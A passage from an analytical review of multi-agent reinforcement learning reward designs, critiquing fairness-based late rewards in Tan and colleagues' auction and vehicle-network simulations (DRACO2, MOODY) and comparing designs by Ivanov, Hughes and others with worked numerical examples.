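The weight η equals 1/t at step t, so the best response determines the whole action at step 1 but only 1% of it at step 100. Averaging keeps the bidders from chasing each other's latest move but also makes them slow to change. If t keeps counting from one game to the next, as the published pseudocode suggests, a new best response after 100 games makes up less than 0.01% of the action. The newer responses would take roughly another 100 games to make up half of the average.

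Fictitious self-play has been proven to converge only in certain classes of games. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that it is not guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium in their game, and they justify using it by its results. They report that overall performance was much better than with reinforcement learning alone, but they give no figures.

The best response comes from an actor-critic method, in which one network (the actor) proposes actions and another (the critic) estimates the value of situations. Both take recent history as input, including the bidder's wealth, its last payoff, the number of bidders and past prices. The actor outputs a probability distribution over prices and back-off values, and samples one of each. If the back-off value is above a threshold, the bidder submits its price. Otherwise, it stays out for a while. Tan and colleagues set this threshold by hand, and a higher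 one makes bidders hold back more often, so part of the restraint in these markets comes from the threshold rather than from learning.

After each step, the bidder compares what happened with what the critic expected:

δ = u − ū + V(S′) − V(S)

In this formula, u is the payoff, ū is a running average of past payoffs, and V(S) and V(S′) are the critic's estimates of the situation's value before and after the step. A positive δ makes the action more likely in future, and a negative δ makes it less likely. Suppose a bidder with an average payoff of 4 wins a job worth 10, and the critic's estimate falls from 20 to 12 because the bidder is now busy. Then δ = 10 − 4 + 12 − 20 = −2, so the actor becomes less likely to take such a job, even though its payoff was above average.

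The short-term bidder uses the same formula, so its name is slightly misleading. It does not discount future rewards, and its critic can learn that winning a cheap job now blocks a better one later. Its losses to DRACO2 may not come from ignoring the future, since it also lacks the late reward and the networks that help DRACO2 explore and condense its observations.

### How the late reward enters

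DRACO2 condenses the recent history into a list of features for the actor and critic instead of feeding them raw payoffs. A forward model uses these features and the bidder's action to predict the next features and payoff. An inverse model uses the features before and after a step to predict which action the bidder took. The inverse model pushes the features to keep what the bidder can influence and drop the rest.

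The curiosity module uses the forward model's prediction error as a reward. A bidder is therefore rewarded for trying actions whose consequences it predicts badly, even when no payoff follows. This gives it a signal to learn from during the long wait for the late reward.

When a game ends and the late reward arrives, a credit-assignment network trains on the features of the most recent steps to predict their payoffs, followed by the late reward. Its attention layer gives each step a weight for its relevance to the late reward, and the weights add up to 1. The bidder uses only these weights and discards the predictions. The network trains once per game but keeps weighting new steps during the next game, so the late reward from one game can affect what the bidder learns from payoffs in the next.

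The reward that finally reaches the actor and critic is

r = ξL + (1 − ξ)εu

where L is the forward model's prediction error, u is the payoff from the auction, and ε is the attention weight of the step. The constant ξ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the balance between curiosity and payoff. Tan and colleagues fix it in advance but do not state its value. With ξ = 0.2 and invented numbers for two steps, the calculation looks like this:

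| | Step 1: wins a job | Step 2: bids and loses |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff u | 10 | −1 |
| Prediction error L | 0.5 | 2 |
| Attention weight ε | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Curiosity part, ξL | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Payoff part, (1 − ξ)εu | 6.4 | −0.16 |
| Reward r | 6.5 | 0.24 |

The bidder lost money in step 2, but the step still earns a small positive reward because its result was surprising. If both steps had a weight of 0.5, the rewards would be 4.1 and 0. In this example, the attention weights make the first step more attractive by about 60%.

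The number of steps that share the weights also matters. Over 150 steps, the average weight is 1/150, and a payoff of 10 with that weight contributes about 0.05 to r, while a prediction error of 0.5 contributes 0.1. Taken literally, the formula could let curiosity outweigh profit for most of a game, depending on the scale of the payoffs and on ξ.

### What the bidders earned

In the mixed first-price market, where the late reward was each bidder's own profit, the two DRACO2 bidders earned the most, followed by the two curiosity bidders and then the two short-term bidders. DRACO2 also learned faster than the curiosity bidders, and its forward model settled at a lower prediction error. DRACO2's success came at the other bidders' expense, and the market's fairness index was low. DRACO2 also had the advantage in the second-price market.

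These contests show that attention weights help a bidder make money from weaker rivals. They provide less evidence of how each algorithm would perform in a market of its own, because some of DRACO2's profit comes from jobs that the other bidders lost.

Tan and colleagues then let six DRACO2 bidders compete with one another, again with profit as the late reward. In the first-price auction, only four of the six reached the maximum accumulated payoff, but the average payoff was still higher than in the mixed market. When Jain's index replaced profit as the late reward, the average payoff rose further and the fairness index was much higher. The average payoff also rose in the second-price auction, although they report no fairness comparison for it.

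According to Tan and colleagues, all agents received better payoffs with the fairness reward. But the curves they compare are averages over six bidders, and an average can rise without everyone gaining. Suppose four bidders earn the maximum of 100 and the other two earn 40 each, for an average of 80. If the two trailing bidders catch up, the average rises to 100, but the four leaders earn the same as before and can gain only if the maximum rises.

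Tan and colleagues say that all six bidders in their auction could reach the maximum together. If so, no bidder has to give up a gain for the group to do better, as an agent must in the prisoner's dilemma. Six bidders whose jobs last six steps each could take turns, and each would become free as its turn came round and win 25 jobs per game without facing a rival. The auction would then resemble the example of the fast and slow services, where the players need help to coordinate and an outsider can provide it at no cost. A late reward that steers bidders into coordinating is useful, but it might still fail to make a leading bidder accept less.

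### Two runs

Tan and colleagues describe their comparison of the profit and fairness rewards in the first-price auction as "two independent simulation results". In the text, they give no payoff figures for either and no measure of spread between runs. Tan's thesis, which includes the same experiment and calls the algorithm MALFOY, describes the comparison the same way. Elsewhere in the thesis, Tan repeats simulations of vehicle networks seven times to allow for randomness.

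Repeating the simulation would be especially valuable here. The six profit-driven bidders had the same algorithm and initial wealth, but four ended up at the maximum and two did not. An early lucky win may have been enough to separate them. Another run with the same profit reward might leave three bidders at the maximum, or all six, and the advantage of the fairness reward would then look quite different.

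The average payoff moved in the same direction in the second-price auction, which gives some reassurance. But if the reward made no difference and each comparison were a coin flip, both comparisons would favour fairness one time in four. The thesis also uses more cautious wording, with "increase" in place of the paper's claim that the method could "maximize" individual gain and social welfare.

### Relevance without direction

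The fairness score is used to train the credit-assignment network but does not appear in the formula for r. The network sets the weights, which rescale payoffs that the bidder earned anyway. Each weight measures how relevant a step was to the score, but not whether the step made the score better or worse.

Suppose that in step 1 of the worked example, a bidder that was already far ahead took a job from one that had won nothing, which lowered the final fairness score. A well-trained network gives this step a weight of 0.8 because it affected the score, so the bidder receives 6.5 for it instead of 4.1. The more accurately the network identifies the steps that reduced fairness, the more strongly the bidder learns to repeat them.

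Restraint fares no better. If staying out of an auction costs nothing, the payoff is zero, and zero multiplied by any weight is still zero. If staying out costs 1, as the general version of the model allows, a weight of 0.2 turns the cost into −0.16 and a weight of 0.8 turns it into −0.64. The more an act of restraint helped the group, the more the formula discourages it. (This assumes that the weights cannot be negative, which is usual for attention layers. Tan and colleagues specify only that they add up to 1.)

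The weights could still encourage fairness indirectly if the network happened to give high weights to wins that narrowed the gap between bidders and low weights to wins that widened it. Because the weights add up to 1, more weight on some steps means less on others, and payoffs with low weights have less influence on what a bidder learns. The bidder would therefore learn to prefer wins that narrowed the gap. But the network is trained only to predict accurately, and a win that widens the gap can be just as informative as one that narrows it.

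The network also lacks information it needs for the prediction. Its inputs include one bidder's history and the public prices, but not how much each rival received. Suppose a bidder has earned 20 of the 120 paid in total. If its five rivals earned 20 each, the index is 1. If one rival earned 100 and the others nothing, the index is 0.23. With only one score per game, the network would need many games to learn from whatever indirect evidence its inputs contain.

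The bidders may have behaved differently because the profit reward made them more aggressive and removing it calmed them down. Accumulated profit is the sum of the payoffs, so the steps with the largest payoffs are the most relevant to it. Suppose two payoffs of 10 and 2 have weights in the same proportion, 0.83 and 0.17. The weighted payoffs are then about 8.3 and 0.33, so a win that was five times as valuable now counts as 25 times as valuable. A bidder trained on such rewards would pursue big wins at almost any price. The fairness score has no such direct link to the size of a bidder's payoffs, so its weights may be more even. If this explanation is right, almost any late reward unrelated to profit would have had a similar effect, but nobody has tested it.

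### A second route in the thesis

Tan's thesis describes a more direct connection between the late reward and behaviour. There, the payoff u in the step when the late reward arrives is

u = short-term payoff + 0.5 × late reward

With this term, a higher fairness score means a higher reward, so the bidders have an incentive to raise it. Since they use average reward, the critic could in principle carry that incentive back to earlier steps without discounting it. The objection that the late reward works only through attention weights therefore applies to the paper but not fully to the thesis.

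The two accounts are hard to reconcile because the thesis attributes the auction results to the 2022 paper, whose reward formula has no such term. The term also conflicts with the thesis's argument, a few pages earlier, against adding the two kinds of reward. The published code might show which version produced the results.

Even if the direct term was active, it may have been too small to matter. Jain's index cannot exceed 1, so the term adds at most 0.5 to a single step's payoff, and the bidder then multiplies that by the attention weight and by 1 − ξ. In the earlier example of one bidder with 60 and five with 12 each, the weight on fairness had to exceed 90 before the leading bidder did better under equality. The weight here is 0.5. Payoffs in the simulation may be much smaller, but the thesis does not report them in the text.

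Under the same formula, an accumulated profit of 60 would add 30 to the final payoff, which is 60 times the most that fairness could add. Replacing profit with fairness would therefore change what the late reward measures and make it far smaller. If the bidders became less aggressive, either change could be responsible.

### Missing comparisons

A late reward with no useful content would separate these explanations. The broker could pay every bidder a constant 0.5 at the end of each game, or send the fairness score of a randomly chosen earlier game. If bidders trained this way earned as much and shared as evenly as those given the real score, their improvement could not be due to fairness. If they behaved like the profit-driven bidders, the real score would have to be causing the improvement, though how it does so would still be puzzling.

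Tan and colleagues also did not give the fairness reward to the short-term bidders. They could have added it to the payoff in the last step of each game and changed nothing else. Without this comparison, it is unclear whether steering with a fairness score requires DRACO2. The curiosity and attention modules clearly helped bidders compete for profit in the mixed markets, but that is a different task from steering bidders toward fairness.

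They did not try a more frequent fairness reward either. The broker could use the fairness of payments so far as a shaping potential and reward each bidder after every job with the change in the fairness index. Suppose one bidder has received 30 and the other five have received 10 each, which gives an index of 0.76. A next job paying 10 would lower the index to 0.64 if it went to the leader and raise it to 0.79 if it went to one of the others. The bidders would learn immediately which outcome was fairer, and their overall incentive would stay the same. If this worked at least as well as the late score, the reward would not need to be delayed.

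All the fairness-trained bidders also competed only with one another. In the mixed markets, DRACO2 bidders with a profit reward did well at the expense of less aggressive rivals, and bidders that a fairness reward had made less aggressive could lose out to them in the same way. A market with five fairness-trained bidders and one profit-trained bidder would show whether owners could safely keep the fairness reward. Tan concedes in the thesis that real-life selfish agents do not have to respect system goals.

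### A payoff that rewards overbidding

The second-price auction has a separate problem. In the textbook version, a bidder has a private value v for the item, and its payoff if it wins is v − p. Its own bid affects whether it wins, but not what it pays. This makes it safe to bid the true value. Tan's simulation calculates the payoff from the bid b instead. Suppose a bidder values a job at 10 and the highest rival bid is 6:

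| Bid | Textbook payoff, v − p | Simulated payoff per step of the job, b − p |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 4 | 4 |
| 20 | 4 | 14 |

The two payoffs agree only when the bidder bids exactly its value. Under the simulated rule, a higher bid raises both the chance of winning and the payoff from winning, so only the limit set by its wealth keeps a bidder from bidding more. If two bidders with equal wealth both bid their limit, the winner earns nothing. If one is richer, it can outbid the other and earn the difference. Payoffs add to wealth, so the richer bidder can bid even more next time, and an early lead may grow.

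Tan notes in the thesis that budget limits and joining costs would complicate bidding even with the textbook payoff. But with the bid b in place of the value v, a rise in the average payoff no longer shows that jobs went to the bidders that valued them most. Winners may only have bid further above their nearest rivals. For example, if five bidders stay out and the sixth bids 20, it pays nothing and the simulation credits it with 20 for each step of the job, whatever the job is worth to it.

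The paper also doesn't make clear what Jain's index measures in this auction. It defines the index over payments from the broker to the bidders, but in a forward auction the bidders pay the broker. If the index uses the bidders' payments instead, it is highest when all bidders pay the same amount. Two bidders who each paid 6 would then count as equal, even if one valued its purchase at 20 and the other at 7.

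### Who pays for the bidders' gain

Social welfare in these results excludes the broker, so it can reflect the bidders' gains in the reverse auction without reflecting the broker's losses. Whether this happened can only be inferred from the set-up, because Tan and colleagues report neither prices nor the broker's spending.

At most one job is available in each step, so the bidders' total payoff can rise in only a few ways. They can leave fewer jobs unfilled, spend less on joining auctions that they lose, run out of wealth less often, or collect more for each job. Suppose that the broker buys 150 jobs of equal length in a game and that two losing bidders each pay 1 to compete for every job:

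| | Broker pays | Joining costs | Bidders' total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contested jobs at 10 each | 1,500 | 300 | 1,200 |
| Bidders take turns, jobs at 10 each | 1,500 | 0 | 1,500 |
| Contested jobs at 12 each | 1,800 | 300 | 1,500 |

The bidders gain 300 whether they take turns or raise their prices. When they take turns, the gain comes from saved joining costs, and the broker pays no more than before. The seven parties together are then 300 better off, provided those costs weren't going to anyone else. When the bidders raise their prices, the broker pays the whole 300 and the seven gain nothing overall. A graph of the bidders' average payoff would look the same in both cases.

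Competition may not have held prices down in the simulation. The paper describes the first-price auction as one in which the lowest bid wins, but in the thesis each bidder's score is price multiplied by duration, and the highest score wins. Taken literally, the bidder with the largest total charge wins, and only the bidders' wealth limits what they can charge. A larger charge is not always a loss to the broker, because longer jobs may be worth more to it, but the simulation does not assign the broker any value for the work.

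The fairness reward might even encourage the bidders to raise prices together. Tan and colleagues point out that Jain's index is the reciprocal of a normalised form of a standard measure of market concentration, so an even split of payments looks like a competitive market. Harder competition usually reduces sellers' earnings, but in these simulations the bidders earned more as the split became more even. Cartels can produce the same combination by bid rotation, in which members take turns to win while the others stay out or bid too high. Every member receives an equal share, the index is close to 1, and the buyer overpays. The results do not show that the bidders did this, but a score based only on how evenly payments are spread could not be used to distinguish bid rotation from fair competition.

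An auction's vulnerability to collusion depends partly on its rules. *Learning and Collusion in Multi-unit Auctions* (Brânzei, Derakhshan and colleagues) studies repeated sales of many identical items, such as carbon licences, and finds that only one of the two main variants is susceptible to collusion among bidders. In a second-price auction, bidders can gain at the seller's expense by keeping the second-highest bid low. With textbook payoffs, a winner who values the item at v and pays p gains v − p, and the seller receives p, so their combined gain is v at any price. A lower price then moves money from the seller to the winner, and total welfare rises only if the item goes to someone who values it more.

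## Follow-up simulations in vehicle networks with several objectives

The six-bidder auctions were invented games, but the same research group also simulated a road junction where cars bid for computing time while traffic comes and goes. It developed three algorithms for this setting, and only the last, MOODY, gives the cars a delayed fairness reward. MOODY includes the fairness score in the reward, which removes one of the main objections to the auction experiments.

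### Cars that bid for computing time

A self-driving car has to interpret camera images and plan its movements, and its own computer may be too slow to do everything in time. *Multi-Agent Distributed Reinforcement Learning for Making Decentralized Offloading Decisions* (Tan, Khalili and colleagues, 2022) models cars that can send this work to a nearby computer or a more distant one. A roadside unit auctions the available slots. If n slots are free, the n highest bidders win, and each pays the highest losing bid.

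A car can also back off and bid later, when there may be less competition, but every request has a deadline. In the traffic simulations, the deadline is 100 milliseconds for planning a movement and 500 for interpreting an image. A car sees whether it won, what the final prices were and how busy the computers are, but not what other cars bid or what a slot is worth to them.

A winning car receives the textbook payoff v − p, so this auction avoids the flaw that rewarded overbidding in the six-bidder version. Losing carries a penalty c, and backing off is penalized too. The penalty for losing still makes it worthwhile to bid above v. If a slot is worth 10 to a car and the penalty for losing is 4, paying 13 leaves the car 3 worse off, while losing leaves it 4 worse off. The car should therefore bid up to 14.

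The cars also receive a small, immediate social reward when total use of the computers is low.

### Equilibria when conditions stay the same

Tan and colleagues prove that this auction has Nash equilibria if conditions do not change. When there are enough slots for everyone, the price is zero and a car only decides whether to back off. Its decision changes its own waiting cost and the load it adds, while the rest of its reward depends on the other cars. This makes the auction a potential game, meaning that one function for the whole group changes by exactly as much as a car's payoff whenever that car alone changes its decision. Where the function is highest, no car can gain by changing alone, so that point is an equilibrium.

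The proof for scarce slots uses two bidders and one slot. According to Tan, each bidder's best bid is (v + c)/(1 + λ), where λ is zero unless the bidder's spending limit binds. Tan concludes that an equilibrium exists and that it maximises social welfare, defined as the bidders' total utility. The welfare claim is doubtful because this total leaves out the auctioneer. If two bidders value a slot at 10 and 8 and have no other costs, their total utility is 2 when both bid their values, but 10 when the lower-value bidder bids 0.

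These proofs do not show that cars will learn to reach an equilibrium in changing traffic, so the group ran simulations. With 30 stationary cars, the short-term algorithm DRACO cut failed requests by 40% on average compared with cars that did not learn. A request fails if the roadside unit rejects it or the computers do not complete it before its deadline. When cars could rebid up to five times, DRACO also reduced rebidding by 32%. Cars with small budgets improved the most, because they learned to wait where they could not outbid others. Tan sees this as a gain in fairness, although the cars were not rewarded for fairness.

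### Late rewards for the car's own profit

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Network Resource Allocation through Auction* (Tan, Khalili and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to late rewards and reports reductions of up to 30% in failed requests, communication overhead and variation in load. Tan's thesis describes tests of DRACO2, under the name MALFOY, in the same setting. Every 2,000 steps, each car received its own accumulated payoff, rescaled, as the late reward. Because this long-term reward was private, the results are not evidence about steering cars towards fairness.

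The cars trained at a simulated four-way junction with plenty of computing capacity, and then faced harsher conditions:

| | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity per step | 60 units | 10–20 units |
| New cars | One every 2.2 seconds | One every second |
| Driving speed | 10 km/h | 30 km/h |
| Cars at the junction | 22–29, changing slowly | 14–30, changing in bursts |

Each car requests 80 units of computing every 100 steps and another 80 every 500 steps, an average of 0.96 units per step. Twenty-five cars would need about 24 units per step, which is well below the training capacity but above the test capacity.

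With new traffic under the training conditions, 4% of requests failed with DRACO, 18% less than with cars that did not learn. DRACO2 cut the failure rate by a further 34%, to about 2.6%. In the harsher test, without retraining, DRACO's failure rate was 20% below that of the non-learning cars, and DRACO2's was 23% below DRACO's. DRACO also used the late reward, but linked it only to the action just before it, so some of DRACO2's advantage may come from tracing the reward further back. Its curiosity module and more compact view of past events could also explain the difference.

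### MOODY's four objectives

Tan, Khalili and Karl (2024), in *Multi-Objective Optimization Using Adaptive Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, gave the cars two immediate and two late objectives:

| Objective | Whose outcome | When the car learns it |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from the auction | The car's own | Immediately |
| Use of computing capacity | The group's | Immediately |
| Share of requests that fail | The car's own | After 2,000 steps |
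| Jain's index of payments | The group's | After 2,000 steps |

Each car has a private weight for every objective, and the simulation redraws these weights at random intervals to imitate owners whose preferences change. The reward is

r = w₁ × payoff + w₂ × failure rate + w₃ × capacity use + w₄ × fairness

where w₁ + w₃ = 1 and w₂ + w₄ = 1. (The failure rate presumably counts as a negative number, since cars are supposed to reduce it.)

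In MOODY, a fairer outcome directly raises a car's reward, unlike in DRACO2's published formula. MOODY still multiplies the reward by an attention weight and adds a curiosity bonus, but the reward it multiplies now includes fairness.

The delay of 2,000 steps is only two seconds at one millisecond per step, and a car makes about 24 requests in that time. It could still be long for the learning algorithm, which, unlike its predecessors, discounts later rewards. Tan and colleagues do not state the discount factor. A reward 2,000 steps away would keep 14% of its weight at a factor of 0.999 per step, but only about two billionths at 0.99. The attention module, as its formula is written, only rescales the rewards of earlier steps, although they describe it as crediting late rewards to earlier actions. The critic has to propagate the fairness score back to those steps.

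### A shared start and retraining on demand

Before deployment, all cars train from a shared model. Each car takes a copy, draws a set of weights and trains for three steps. It then sends a coordinator the direction in which training changed its copy, without sharing its data. The coordinator combines these directions, updates the shared model and sends out new copies. The aim is a starting point that needs little further training, whatever weights a car has.

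The cars have no coordinator after deployment. Each car keeps predicting its delayed rewards. When one arrives, the car compares its latest prediction error with the average of the past ten errors and trains for one more step if the latest is larger. MOODY cars spent 9–15% of their time retraining, much of it soon after deployment.

### Results against DRACO2 and plain actor-critic

In the harsher test environment, with computing capacity cut to 10 units per step, MOODY did best on fairness and on failed requests:

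| | MOODY | DRACO2 | Plain actor-critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness index | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| MOODY's failure rate in comparison | – | 16% lower | 30% lower |
| Retraining after deployment | When predictions worsened | First 10,000 steps | None |

MOODY also achieved 46–77% higher utility than the other algorithms, and its load varied 19% less than DRACO2's. Tan and colleagues ran each test several times and reported confidence intervals, so these results are more reliable than the auction comparison, which used two runs.

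The fairness gap is modest. With 25 cars, the index is 0.92 if 23 pay the same amount and two pay nothing. An index of 0.86 corresponds to between 21 and 22 paying cars.

The paper claims that MOODY beats its rivals on all four objectives, one of which is high use of computing capacity, yet it reports that MOODY used 5–14% less than they did. DRACO's reward had favoured low use, so the group may have changed the goal between papers without changing how it judged the results.

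The comparison does not isolate the effect of a late fairness reward. All three kinds of car appear to have had the same objectives with randomly changing weights, so they differed in their algorithm and its training. MOODY could keep adapting to the new conditions, DRACO2 had ten seconds of simulated time to adapt, and the actor-critic cars relied on what they had already learned. More retraining could account for much of MOODY's lead.

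The shared starting model is another possible cause. Every MOODY car started the test with the same model, whereas DRACO2 cars had trained independently beforehand. Cars that start with identical, well-trained policies have less opportunity to diverge as the profit-driven bidders did in the six-bidder auction, and that alone might make their payments more even.

### Mixed traffic

Tan and colleagues also had MOODY and DRACO2 cars compete at the same junction. MOODY's failure rate hardly changed. DRACO2 cars had fewer failed requests than when they competed only with each other, which halved the gap to MOODY, and overall fairness improved. In the mixed six-bidder auctions, by contrast, the more capable algorithm had profited at the others' expense.

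This is encouraging for anyone who wants to introduce such an algorithm gradually. However, the size of the benefit did not depend on the share of MOODY cars, which is hard to explain. If MOODY cars helped by staying out of crowded auctions, more of them should have helped more. The experiment also did not test cars with a fairness objective against purely selfish ones, since the DRACO2 cars seem to have had fairness among their objectives too. It therefore does not show whether a car would do worse by pursuing fairness when its rivals do not.

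### Why the weight on fairness hardly mattered

If a delayed fairness reward steers the cars, those that give it more weight should behave differently. Tan and colleagues found that neither fairness nor the failure rate changed much with the weights. They attribute this to a correlation between the two, with fewer of a car's requests failing when fairness is high. On this reading, much the same behaviour suits cars with different preferences, and a car that takes fairness into account also improves its own results.

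The correlation does appear in their data, but it may not mean that fairness helps the cars. Part of it follows from how they measure fairness. A car pays nothing for a failed request, so cars with many failures pay less than the rest and lower the fairness index. Traffic could also affect both measures. The number of cars in the test varies between 14 and 30, and when few are present, more requests succeed and payments may become more equal, regardless of what the cars have learned.

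The test of the weights was also weak. Because w₂ and w₄ add up to 1, a car that puts less weight on fairness must put more on its own failure rate. If the two objectives move together, this swap changes the car's incentives very little. No car could set both late weights to zero, so the experiment never compared a late reward with no late reward.

The cars may not have been able to act on their weights. The inputs the paper lists for the learning model include a car's requests, its wealth, past prices and its last reward, but not its current weights. Between rounds of retraining, a change in a car's weights could affect its decisions only through that last reward. All cars also started from a model trained on many different sets of weights, and a few steps of retraining may not have changed it much.

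Even a car that knew its weights would gain little reward from making payments fairer. If 24 cars pay 10 each and one pays 20, the fairness index is 0.97. If the car paying 20 cuts its payments to 10, the index rises to 1, and that car's reward rises by at most 0.03. Over the same 2,000 steps, it also collects payoffs from about 24 requests. Unless those payoffs are tiny, they will affect what it learns much more than the fairness reward does.

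Other incentives had little effect at this junction either. In the thesis, Tan randomised how much each DRACO2 car valued its requests and its cost of backing off. Neither had much correlation with the car's failure rate (0.008 and 0.007). Tan takes this as evidence of robustness, because cars can make up for a low valuation by waiting longer. But it also suggests that capacity and traffic largely determine how many requests fail, in which case changing the fairness weight would have little effect here. A more demanding test would fully retrain the cars with w₄ at 0 and at 1, at a junction where some cars can win more slots by crowding out others. If the cars still behaved the same at both settings, the fairness reward would not be steering them.

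## Simulations of other reward designs for self-interested agents

None of the auction or junction experiments tested the effect of delay by giving the same social reward early in one run and late in another. Other research groups have tried different ways to make self-interested agents take account of one another, in games about foraging, sharing resources and paying taxes. Their designs differ in what the reward measures, who receives it, when it arrives and how heavily it is weighted. Most of these experiments test whether agents respond to a social reward at all, and only one changes just the timing.

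### Mixing private and social rewards

The simplest design gives each agent a mixture of its own reward and a social one:

agent's reward = (1 − λ) × own reward + λ × social reward

The weight λ runs from 0 for a selfish agent to 1 for a fully social one. With two agents and a social reward equal to the sum of their rewards, the formula reduces to the agent's own reward plus λ times the other's. This is the same payoff sharing that made cooperation stable in the prisoner's dilemma.

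Ivanov, Egorov and Shpilman (2021), in *Balancing Rational and Other-Regarding Preferences in Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, show what the weight does in a prisoner's dilemma where agent 2 has a third option, to sacrifice its own payoff. Each cell gives agent 1's payoff first:

| | Agent 2 defects | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 sacrifices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 defects | 5, 5 | 15, 0 | 21, 0 |
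| Agent 1 cooperates | 0, 15 | 10, 10 | 21, 0 |

They trained agents at eleven values of λ. Both agents defected up to 0.3 and cooperated from 0.4 to 0.8. From 0.9, agent 2 cooperated while agent 1 defected. Compared with mutual cooperation, this raises the total payoff by only 5%, from 20 to 21, but lowers Jain's index from 1 to 0.5. Setting λ too high can therefore be as undesirable as setting it too low, at least if the social reward measures only the total payoff.

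The learners changed their behaviour at slightly lower values of λ than expected from the payoffs alone. If the social reward is the sum, cooperating with a cooperator is advantageous only once λ reaches 0.5, and sacrificing only above 0.91.

### When agents leave at different times

A designer can calculate the social part in two ways. One is to add up all the agents' rewards at each step and give every agent the sum. The other is to estimate each agent's long-run value and add up those values. Ivanov and colleagues call these the short-term and long-term approaches. The two sums are mathematically equal if all agents play for the same number of steps, but they can differ if some leave early.

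Suppose that the only reward in a game is −1 when an agent dies, and that an agent receives nothing after its own death. Agent 1 dies at step 100 and agent 2 at step 200. With a discount factor of 0.99, their values at the start are:

| | Own loss only | Sum of the losses the agent witnesses | Sum of both agents' values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | −0.37 | −0.37 | −0.50 |
| Agent 2 | −0.13 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

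In the middle column, agent 1 does better than agent 2 by dying first, because it is no longer there when agent 2 dies. If both agents were to die at step 200, each would lose 0.268. An agent that deliberately died at step 199 would lose only 0.135, because it would avoid the other agent's loss. The other agent could then do the same at step 198. Adding the agents' values removes this incentive, since both losses count for both agents no matter who dies first. If the game instead rewards agents for finishing a task, agents under the short-term approach may delay finishing so that they can witness the others' rewards.

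Ivanov and colleagues tested this in Eldorado, a survival game in which two agents look for food and water and can steal from each other by attacking. An agent receives −1 if it dies and 1 if it survives for 1,000 steps. Selfish agents kept attacking and lived for about 800 steps on average. Actor-critic agents with a common reward did much worse, which Ivanov and colleagues attribute to a race to die first. With Q-learning, one method with a common reward did worse than the selfish agents and another did better, though not quite as well as agents trained on combined values.

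The same problem could affect a fairness score given at the end of a game. In the 150-step auction, all six bidders are still present when the score is given. But at a road junction, a car that leaves before the next score would have no incentive to improve it, unless the designer sends it the score later or uses an estimate before it leaves.

Combining long-run values also lets the designer use measures other than the sum, such as the minimum, which rewards agents for helping whoever is worst off. Suppose a controller gives one of two agents a reward of 1 in each of two steps, and the second reward doubles if it goes to the same agent. The minimum of the agents' rewards is 0 in each step whoever gets the reward, so a short-term minimum cannot distinguish sharing from favouritism. A fairness index computed after each auction round has the same problem. Sharing the rewards raises the minimum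 of the agents' long-run values but lowers their sum.

With the sum, one of Eldorado's actor-critic agents collected all the resources and had most of the lifetime. With the minimum of long-run values, both agents lived for close to the full 1,000 steps.

Long-run values had no such advantage in Harvest, a game where five agents pick apples for 1,000 steps. Apples grow back faster when there are other apples nearby, and never grow back in a bare patch. Selfish agents stripped the trees and collected about 200 apples. Agents trained on the sum of long-run values collected more than 800, but agents with the simple reward mixture, fully weighted towards the total, collected even more. Since all five agents stay for the whole game, the two sums are equal in theory, and the simpler method may have been easier to train. Ivanov and colleagues ran each experiment only three times, so small differences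 between methods are uncertain.

### Envy and guilt

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted an economic model of people who dislike inequality. Each agent loses some of its reward when others have more than it does, which they compare to envy, and when it has more than others, which they compare to guilt:

reward = own reward − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

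N is the number of agents, and the sums run over all the others. The term e is an agent's recent income. It shrinks by a constant factor at every step and rises by whatever the agent earns in that step. Without this smoothing, an agent that picked an apple one step before its neighbour would seem richer for that step and poorer in the next.

The strongest results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. If one of five agents has a recent income of 10 and the other four have 4 each, guilt reduces the top earner's reward by 0.3 in that step, while envy reduces the reward of each of the others by 7.5.

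Hughes and colleagues tested the design in two games, Harvest and Cleanup. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a polluted river. Everyone benefits from a clean river, so each agent would rather pick apples while others clean. In both games, agents can also fine one another. The agent imposing the fine loses 1 unit of reward, and the target loses 50.

Guilt worked well in Cleanup. Two of the five agents regularly cleaned the river, and the group earned much more than selfish agents did. An agent that has earned more than the others can reduce its guilt by cleaning, since this creates apples for them. But this worked only when most of the agents had guilt, because selfish agents could exploit the guilty ones. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little.

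Envy worked in Harvest, where a single envious agent could make the whole group's harvest sustainable by fining agents that picked too much, although the group lost a large share of its gains to those fines. It did not help in Cleanup, where fining an agent for picking apples does not make cleaning more attractive to it.

### Delivering the same reward late

Hughes and colleagues then delayed the social part of the reward without changing its formula. Guilt no longer improved results in Cleanup, and envy no longer led to effective policing in Harvest. In both games, the social reward worked only if it arrived at about the same time as the behaviour it was meant to change.

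They see inequity aversion as an early warning system. In Harvest, stripping a patch of apples brings an immediate gain, but the loss comes much later, when nothing grows back. An agent without a social reward has to link that loss to the earlier harvesting. With inequity aversion, a social penalty arrives during the harvesting, so the agent does not have to make that link.

A delayed penalty can also discourage the wrong behavior. Suppose an agent in Cleanup picks apples for a while and then goes to the river. If the guilt penalty for the apples arrives while the agent is cleaning, an algorithm that attributes penalties to recent actions will discourage cleaning.

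This is direct evidence against assuming that a social reward will work equally well when it comes late. The conditions were also favourable, because the agents could see everyone's recent income at every step. Bidders in a private auction would have less information to help them interpret a late penalty.

However, the agents received late rewards and penalties throughout the game, whereas a final fairness score arrives only once, when the game is over. The agents also used a standard actor-critic algorithm with no component for linking late rewards to earlier steps. The experiment therefore shows that delay can remove the benefit of a social reward for ordinary learners, but other algorithms might handle the delay better.

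### Rewarding agents for staying near the average

In the auctions, all six bidders received the same fairness score. Jiang and Lu (2019), in *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, instead give each agent a reward that depends on its own distance from the group average:

reward = (ū / c) / (ε + |u/ū − 1|)

Here, u is the agent's average reward so far, ū is the average of u over all agents, and c is the most an agent can earn in one step. The constant ε, set to 0.1, prevents division by zero. The numerator rewards the group for using its resources, and the denominator penalises an agent when its u is above or below ū.

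Suppose four agents take turns using a resource that pays 1 per step, and together they use it 90% of the time. The group average ū is then 0.225:

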